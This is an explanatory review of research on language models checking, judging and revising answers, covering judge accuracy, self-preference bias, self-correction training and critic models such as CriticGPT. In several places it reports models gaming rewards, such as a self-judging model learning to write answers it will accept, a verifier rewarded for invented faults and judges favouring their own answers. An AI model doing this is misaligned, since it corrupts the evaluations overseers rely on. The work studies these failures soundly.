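The researchers then tested 29 models as judges of every step. GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy, 86.5%, followed by Gemini at 83.4%. Claude scored 70.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%. The weaker judges scored low because they accepted almost every step. In one case, Gemini wrote that an equation held in general but showed this for only one input, and a 36-billion-parameter judge accepted the step without comment.

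Gemini accepted 92.86% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.09% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in GPT-5's or Claude's. GPT-5 likewise caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in its own or Claude's, so much of Gemini's trouble with its own errors must come from their difficulty rather than from favouritism. All three judges found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Gemini's higher acceptance rate for its own correct steps is better evidence of bias, although a model may also find its own style of argument easier to follow.

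Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each model checked its own solutions with how well it wrote them. On most problems, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a weak test, since a model that accepts every step scores the same on checking as on solving, and one that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones scores higher on checking.

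Repeated voting helps a lot with solving problems, but it hardly helped with checking solutions. When the open model gpt-oss-20B judged each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning, the majority verdict on each step was barely better than a single judgment. Letting the model reason at length raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9, on a measure that combines the true positive and true negative rates. Judgments made with little reasoning probably miss the same errors, so voting corrects few of them.

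### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a reference judgement of that answer's quality. Comparing the scores a judge gives to itself and to others does not measure self-preference, because the judge's own answers may be better.

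This still leaves a problem. Unearned votes for its own answers come, by definition, from questions on which the judge did worse than its competitor. These tend to be questions that the judge finds hard, so it may be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from favouritism with a swap. They first recorded the probability that a judge would vote for its own wrong answer over a correct one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and recorded the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

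P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so most of that probability did not reflect a preference for its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave to others'. The researchers applied this comparison to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured was also present when the judge had no answer of its own to favour. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

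Some bias remained, even in stronger models. On open-ended requests, the difference was close to zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 11.9 for the 32-billion one. The remaining difference may still overstate favouritism. A judge that wrongly concludes the answer is B will prefer any solution that ends in B, whoever wrote it. If another model's wrong answer is C, the swap would make this consistency look like self-preference.

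Hiding who wrote an answer does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%, although one would expect it to increase. These results suggest that the bias depends more on the kind of text than on who wrote it.

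*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found more self-preference on answers that the judge identified as its own, especially in programming. This need not contradict the medical study, since the answers a judge identifies as its own are probably those most typical of its style. Some of the bias persisted among the texts most predictable to the judge, so familiar wording cannot fully explain it.

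### Recognising facts before recalling them

Language models can check their own answers even on facts such as the date of a treaty, much as people often recognise a name they could not have recalled. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how this generation-verification gap develops during training and treated it separately from the gap in puzzles such as Sudoku.

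It is hard to count how often a real fact appears in a model's training data, so researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one.

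The models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. With more training, production usually caught up, although the small Phi-4 Mini kept a gap between the two throughout. The training loss, which developers normally watch, did not show when this was happening. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but still recognised many of them.

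After being trained on a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both as correct. The new training text did not identify the old answer as wrong, and real news seldom does either.

Commercial models showed similar gaps. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score half the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judges a right score and a wrong score separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12), and both or neither the rest of the time. More reasoning did not close the gap.

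These figures probably overstate how well models verify their own answers, because the wrong scores came from the researchers. When a model checks its own wrong answer, it has already found that answer plausible enough to give. In the same study, more plausible wrong answers were harder to reject. When asked which song held a given place in the US charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

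### Training a model to verify itself

Chen and colleagues asked whether training could improve self-verification, and whether a model that learned to check its answers would also solve more problems. They used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one copy of each model for 1,000 steps with a reward for correct answers, and another for just as long with a reward only for correct verdicts on its own answers. Each batch for the second copy contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so accepting everything earned no advantage, and the researchers left out problems on which all of the model's answers were wrong.

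The table shows each model's average score at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks and how accurately it judged solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to verify | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
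| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to solve problems did not improve the smallest model's judging, even of its own answers, and it made the middle-sized model a worse judge. The largest model, however, improved at judging almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to verify. The researchers conclude that learning to generate answers does not improve verification, but their figures support this only for the two smaller models, and they tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

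More surprisingly, models rewarded only for verifying answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. Their solutions were also much shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the largest size, compared with 4,458 for the model trained to solve. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, however, the largest model scored 11.7% after learning to verify and 18.1% after learning to solve. At every size, alternating between the two kinds of training gave higher average scores (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%) than training only to solve.

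The researchers also combined self-verification with majority voting, using 32 solutions per problem from the smallest model. When the model had been trained to verify, adding its verdicts to the vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three benchmarks and left a fourth unchanged. The largest gain amounts to one more correct answer out of 30 problems. Without that training, adding the verdicts mostly made no difference or reduced accuracy, and it lowered the untrained model's score on one benchmark by 3.6 points compared with voting alone.

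This training still needs an answer key to determine which verdicts to reward. If the model's own verdicts are used as the reward instead, it can learn to write answers it will accept, as Zhou's self-judging model did.

### A proof writer that grades itself

Proofs usually have no final answer to check against a key, so DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, based its training reward on a trained verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore changed the reward to favor accurate assessments.

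The first step was to train the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier listed the faults in each proof and gave its own score, and its reward was smaller the further that score was from the mathematicians' score. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score when the faults it listed did not exist.

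To close it, the team trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and rates whether the faults it reports are real and justify its score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, although the meta-verifier supplied those ratings.

The proof writer produces a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, its reward is

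0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score that the writer gives itself, and m is the rating of the written assessment. A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns 0. The same proof earns up to 0.24 if the writer admits that it fails and explains why. A perfect proof earns 0.76 if the writer wrongly dismisses it and up to 1 if the writer recognises it. Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, but fixing the flaw pays better still.

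All of this depends on the verifier, because the writer is not penalised for flaws that the verifier misses. The team therefore kept retraining the verifier on the writer's newer and harder proofs as the writer improved. The verifier analysed each of these proofs many times to label it, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. A proof's label was the lowest score it received, provided that enough of the analyses giving that score held up, or 1 if no analysis found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

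Human experts graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These scores took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and when it failed, it could usually identify what was wrong.

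People did the final grading, so this is better evidence for self-verification than a score from the model's own verifier would be. But in each round the writer started as a copy of the verifier and then trained further, so the two were close in ability. The experiment does not show that a small verifier could do the same for a much larger writer.

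## Criticising one's own reasoning and revising it

A verdict only marks an answer as possibly wrong. To improve the answer, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake, fix it, and stop once the answer is right. It can fail at any of these steps.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, give an example in which Qwen2.5-32B tried to find the distance between two parallel lines. Its third step used the wrong projection, which led to a wrong answer. A program with the answer key told the model that the answer was wrong, so the model didn't have to detect the error itself. The model then identified step 4 as the mistake, kept the faulty step 3, and reached another wrong answer. On its next try it identified step 3, used a different formula and got the correct answer, 7, at which point the program stopped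 it. Without the key, the model would have had to judge for itself whether 7 was correct.

### How revision can lower accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and then revises them all. If it changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, it loses 8 right answers and gains 6, so accuracy falls to 78%. This happens even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

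In general, if a share a of the answers is right, and the model fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones, then

change in accuracy = f × (1 − a) − b × a.

Revision raises accuracy only if f / b is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. That threshold is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so a model with better first answers has to make a smaller share of its right answers wrong for the same rate of corrections.

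### Early gains and what lay behind them

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularised a loop in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and critiques kept in the prompt. The prompt also includes example critiques, each with a specific fault and a remedy. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, a good critique would be that this is slow and that the program should use the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead.

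GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, such as making code more readable and chat replies more engaging, when they criticised and revised their own answers. On grade-school maths, however, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its maths answers, although about a quarter of all its maths answers were incorrect. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gain rose to over 5 points.

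The model had trouble locating and correcting errors as well as noticing them. Researchers read 35 failed revisions of code and maths answers. In 33%, the critique misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. The model misapplied good advice in only 6%.

Rewriting an answer several times takes several times as much computation as writing it once, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. Madaan and colleagues checked this in two ways. People preferred ChatGPT's refined answers even when each was compared with four unrefined ones. When GPT-3.5 invented acronyms, its score rose from 41.6 to 48.0 with rewriting but no critique, and to 56.4 with specific critiques, so rewriting alone accounted for a little under half of that gain.

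Critiques can also help by supplying instructions that the first prompt left out. One of Self-Refine's seven tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked for every concept at the start and got 81.8%. Adding self-critique lowered coverage to 75.1%.

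Huang and colleagues focused mainly on reasoning. Papers on two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains, but both methods used the answer key to decide when to stop, so only wrong answers got another try. Accuracy can't fall under that rule, and on multiple-choice questions even random guessing would raise it. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results without the answer key, with up to two rounds of revision.

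| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 kept most of its maths answers, but it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often sounded relevant, and a request to find problems probably pushed the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also affected the results. The most neutral of three prompts lowered GPT-4-Turbo's maths accuracy by only half a percentage point, or one question in 200, but none of the three improved its accuracy.

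Huang and colleagues also compared group criticism with majority voting, using nine responses for each. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that read one another's maths answers and revised their own reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among independent responses reached 88.2%.

Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction without outside feedback or further training, especially on multi-step problems, and steadier gains with outside sources. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. One reason to expect this is that the same rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones can raise accuracy when most first answers are wrong and lower it when most are right.

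### Rewarding corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself on mathematics problems with known answers. After the model's first attempt, they told it that there might be an error, but not whether there was one. They tried several kinds of training, including their own method, SCoRe. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

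| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
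| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers. Imitation training mostly taught models to spoil fewer right answers, and in one case to stop changing answers altogether.

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why training a model on a fixed collection of mistakes may not teach it to correct itself. The model may not learn to correct the different mistakes it makes after training. It can also score just as well in training by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first answer and the revision also led to models leaving their first answer alone.

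SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and keeps first attempts close to the untrained model's, so there are still mistakes to fix. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is ideally above 1. Fixing an answer earns α and breaking one costs α. A bonus this large could in principle teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, but first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without it.

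The second attempt also takes extra computation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8%, so SCoRe's two attempts scored 2.6 points higher while producing roughly twice the output. Correction looked better with a larger computing budget. When the model wrote 32 solutions per problem, voting gained 10.5 points if half were corrections of the other half, compared with 7.4 if all were independent.

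On a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on first attempts and 64.6% on second attempts, while the same model without this training went from 53.7% to 56.7%. SCoRe requires an answer key during training, but not when the trained models revise their answers.

### Second looks by reasoning models

Newer reasoning models often keep checking after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that more than 90% of these checks, averaged over eight models, left the answer unchanged. The checks used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

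*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers in this way, and all five were formatting corrections. Most of the checking repeated the earlier reasoning. These studies count only what happens after a first answer, so they miss any errors a model catches before reaching it.

### Finding the first wrong step

After a check shows that an answer is wrong, the model still has to find the mistake, which is difficult in a long, continuous text. Samanta and colleagues propose Thought-ICS, in which the model writes one step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the answer fails a check, the model receives the numbered steps and identifies the first one it can't justify, without solving the problem again. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the last remaining step.

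The experiments covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In the first experiment, the models were told when their answers didn't match the answer key, and accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points. For comparison, the models also received the same solutions as continuous text instead of numbered steps and had to quote the passage where the error began. They corrected 34% more answers with numbered steps.

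To measure how well the tested models located errors, the researchers had three Claude models mark the first wrong step in each solution. All three agreed 68% of the time. Otherwise, the researchers used the majority's choice, or the median if all three disagreed. The tested models cut the solution at or before the first error 65.5% of the time when the steps were numbered, compared with 47.5% when the solution was continuous text. Continuing from an error-free beginning was 2.7 times as likely to give a correct answer as continuing from one that still contained the error. Some of that difference may arise because errors are easier to find in easier problems.

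Much of the benefit of numbering seems to come from giving the program locations it can use. It could not use 26.9% of the locations given as quotations, compared with 0.8% of those given as step numbers. Where both were usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters cut too late 25% of the time with step numbers and 30% of the time with quotations. The three smaller models showed no clear difference.

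Some of the gain with the answer key comes from repeated tries, since the models had up to ten rounds and stopped as soon as they were right. The continuous-text version had the same advantage, so comparing the two is fair. But the fairest test of locating errors would compare it with fresh attempts from scratch, stopped by the same key. The other baseline, a majority vote among ten answers, did not use the key.

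In the second experiment, the models checked their own answers. The paper defines recall as the share of wrong answers the model flags for correction, and specificity as the share of right answers it leaves alone. For a judge, these are the true negative rate and the true positive rate, respectively.

With the full solution visible, recall was 75.7% and specificity 74.9% across all rounds. The models corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and changed 3.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones. At these average rates, revision raises accuracy only if a model starts below about 73%. A model that started with 80 of 100 answers right would correct 2.2 wrong answers on average but get 3.1 right ones wrong.

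Recall rose over successive rounds while specificity fell sharply. The fall is partly a selection effect, because right answers leave the loop once the model accepts them, and those that remain tend to be ones it has trouble recognising as right.

The researchers then tried a check modelled on chain-of-verification, in which the model answers questions about the solution without seeing it. On first answers, this raised average recall from 55% to 59% and left average specificity at 89%. Some models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-14B's recall rose from 21% to 52% while its specificity fell from 97% to 90%. Llama 3B's recall fell from 77% to 54% while its specificity rose from 43% to 76%.

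In the complete method, the model also saw its critique when it located the error and rewrote the solution. The two gpt-oss models gained 15.9 and 22.2 points, while the other six changed by between −0.4 and 3.9. With Self-Refine, the gpt-oss models gained almost as much, 14.8 and 19.8 points. The complete method was clearly better than Self-Refine on only two models, Llama 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, by 3.7 points each.

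Extra computation may explain much of the gpt-oss result. These are reasoning models, but the researchers had them write their first solutions without their usual private reasoning, so that every step was visible. The larger model's first solutions averaged about 530 tokens, and checking and revising them took about 10,900 more, mostly for checking. Its score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 28% to 83%, but one attempt with normal reasoning and the same number of tokens might have done as well.

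### Training on critiques

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, taught models to write better critiques. They started with two reasoning models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When asked to criticise its own solutions, the smaller model never gave an informative critique, and the larger one gave one only 8.5% of the time.

The training examples came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, criticising their own answers. After a model solved a problem, the researchers told it whether the answer was right. It then wrote a critique that analysed the solution, suggested improvements and gave a verdict. If the answer was wrong, the model used the critique to try again, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was right. The training set had just 1,730 examples, including some ordinary solutions.

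The trained models then criticised and revised their own solutions without an answer key. They stopped when their verdict was "correct" or when they reached a limit of three rounds for the smaller model and one for the larger. The table gives average scores on five sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 64.3% |
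| Same problems, without critiques | 53.9% | 71.6% |
| Double-Checker | 61.9% | 75.4% |

The scores after each round help to separate the effect of critique from that of training. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the smaller model's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, about the same as after training without critiques. One round of critique raised this to 62.7%, and further rounds raised it to about 66.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from revising. The larger model had already improved from 72.1% to 77.7% before any critique, and its round of critique added only 2.1 points.

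Three rounds of critique raised the smaller model's average output on these problems from 13,500 to 24,900 tokens, slightly less than two full attempts would use. Voting between two attempts is no better than making one, because a vote can't break a tie, so critique was a better use of the extra tokens than voting would have been. A longer single attempt might also have helped.

The smaller model's largest gain was on GPQA, where training with critiques and revising raised its score from 20.7% to 44.4%. Two rounds of critique used fewer tokens in total than a single attempt by the model trained without critiques, so extra computation does not explain the gain. But the starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so many of the original answers were probably unfinished or badly formatted. Fixing that may account for part of the gain.

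### Revise or start again?

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared revising a solution with starting again, using equal compute. In its method, a model revises a solution until a revision repeats the previous version word for word, then starts a new one. The method then takes a vote among the final answers. Nearly half of the first revisions changed nothing. When a solution stops changing, more revising is pointless, but the solution may still be wrong.

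With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, criticising and revising its own reasoning matched ordinary majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Voting was also 1.5 points better on average across five other models. Revising used so much computation that it left about a sixth as many votes. However, it was faster than voting at the same accuracy, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question on one processor, compared with 176.5.

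Adding a separate critique before each revision lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on one benchmark and made no clear difference on the others. Another version kept rewriting its solutions, with some randomness, until the budget ran out. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew, which shows that revising without a good way to decide when to stop can greatly reduce accuracy.

The best predictor of whether revision would beat voting was net repair, which Bilal and colleagues define as the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of revisions. Revision scored 1.3 points higher than voting on average when net repair was above 0.25%, and 8.7 points lower when it was negative. Revision beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points in two tests with Gemma 4, but mainly because it put answers into the required format. Developers can first measure net repair on problems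 with known answers, though it may differ on problems without them.

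## Critiques from a separate model

How strong a critic needs to be depends on whether it is helping the judge or the answer's author. A weaker judge needs a critic strong enough to find faults the judge would miss. A weak critic might be enough for a strong author, which can work out the details itself and may need only a hint that something is wrong.

### Why a fault can be easier to check than an answer

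*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a function ChatGPT wrote that was supposed to open only files inside a directory called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A critic model trained by OpenAI pointed out that files in another directory whose name begins with "safedir" would also pass. A reviewer can confirm this by trying a path such as /safedir2/passwords, but without the critique would have had to think of the flaw unprompted.

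One confirmed fault is enough to show that a program is wrong, but no single check shows that it is right, so critiques should mainly raise a judge's true negative rate. That rate falls sharply when strong models write the answers. When an answer is correct, any serious fault the critic reports is false, and the judge has to recognize that. The judge can easily test a claim that names an input to try, but will struggle with one that is vague or depends on facts the judge doesn't know, such as how a particular software library behaves.

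Some faults are also hard to point to, such as a bug spread over many lines of a program. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that on a question such as how to solve climate change, a critique may raise economic questions as hard as the original one.

### Helping people find flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran an early test of critiques with people as judges. They trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game, Minecraft.

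People then looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. In summaries written by the same model, people working alone found faults 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, they found faults 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9.

To test whether people simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. People found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers judged that 71% of the other faults reported with critiques were real, compared with 73% of those reported without them, so people found more faults with almost no loss of accuracy.

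Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking at most about ten minutes, and people could check a critique against the text. A judge that cannot follow the text could not check critiques this way.

### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

A judge can use only the faults that a critic puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether models state all the faults they can detect. They compared three abilities:

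- Generation is the average quality of one answer from the model.
- Discrimination is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it scores as less likely to have a flaw.
- Critique is the quality when the model writes two answers and criticises both, a person rates how serious each stated fault is, and the answer with the less serious fault is kept.

Suppose half of a model's answers are flawless. Always picking the better of two answers would raise the share of flawless answers to 75%. If picking by the model's own scores raises it to 65%, but picking by its critiques raises it only to 58%, the scores contain some information about flaws that the critiques leave out.

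The researchers found a gap of this kind for summaries, and it did not shrink in larger models. They also found one on the logic puzzle 3SAT, but critiques did better than scores on addition and reading comprehension. The gap is only a rough measure of the flaws a model detects but leaves out of its critiques, since other factors affect both sides of the comparison. Someone checks each critique and discounts false claims, which favours critiques. Scores can benefit from cues such as a writing style associated with careless work, even if the model has not detected any particular mistake.

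### A critic trained on planted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate people. McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, wanted to use reinforcement learning, which requires someone to tell good critiques from bad ones. That is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so they paid contractors to insert bugs in programs written by ChatGPT.

In one example, a line of Python created several separate lists. A contractor changed it so that every entry referred to the same list, and editing one would alter them all. The contractor described the bug as if in a code review, checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. Knowing about the bug made it much easier to tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to train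 a GPT-4 critic called CriticGPT.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But a person had already caught all of those natural bugs, so they are weak evidence about the bugs that people miss.

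McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of it not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who assessed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference comes from selection, because contractors reviewed only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed false critiques, since they had no answer key to check them against.

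### Faults found and false alarms

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist or complained about trivial ones, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one.

The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. A program makes CriticGPT quote a passage of code and comment on it, tries four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, and repeats this for four rounds. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

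reward-model score + m × number of passages quoted.

A larger m favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques and deleted or edited comments balanced thoroughness against invented faults better than any setting of m. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented faults, though still more than those of people working alone. These contractors could run the code and look things up. A small language model that reads the critique once has fewer ways to test a doubtful claim, so it may benefit less. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. Even so, in later experiments with language models as judges, a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate.

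How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer that OpenAI uses on its own software. They want it to make comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it is more than 21% likely to be correct. If the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the comment must be more than 75% likely to be correct.

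OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that bothers them too often. Letting the reviewer see the whole codebase and run programs reduced both missed bugs and false alarms. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful, though people sometimes act on bad advice.

Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for a checker that supplies rewards in training. They consider an over-sensitive checker acceptable there, because catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms, but they warn that a model trained on its rewards may become overly cautious.

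They also tested how much reasoning the reviewer needed, using bugs that people had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs while using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. Further reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. These results support the idea that finding a fault can take less work than writing a correct program. However, reducing the reviewer's reasoning hurt its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people.

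### Weak critics for stronger authors

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weak model to critique a stronger one. They argue that even if the weak model cannot solve a problem or judge a solution, it may still be able to suggest that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking. The stronger model can use that hint to find the error itself.

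In their procedure, the strong model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), first answers a question. The weak model, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion), reads the question and the answer and writes a critique. The strong model then reads the question, its first answer and the critique, and writes a new answer.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, critiques raised Phi-4's single-attempt accuracy from 50.51% to 51.99%, or about three more correct answers. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose much more, from 83.84% to 90.40%.

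The larger figure is less impressive than it looks. GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Anything that makes a model change its answers more often can raise this score, even if the new answers are no better. A user without an answer key also can't tell which of the 16 answers is correct.

Each attempt with a critique requires two answers from Phi-4 instead of one. Eight attempts with critiques scored 86.4%, compared with 83.8% for 16 without them. But four with critiques scored 77.3%, compared with 81.3% for eight without, so the benefit depends on how many answers Phi-4 generates. The experiment didn't test having Phi-4 revise its answers without a critique, so some of the gain may come from revising alone.

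To study the quality of critiques, Jin and colleagues reused one critique for every attempt at a question. Where possible, they used the answer key to pick a "best" critique, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "worst" critique, which had done the reverse. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

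| Critique | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 4 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 83.8% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
| A new one for each answer | 77.3% | 90.4% | 84.6% | 90.8% |
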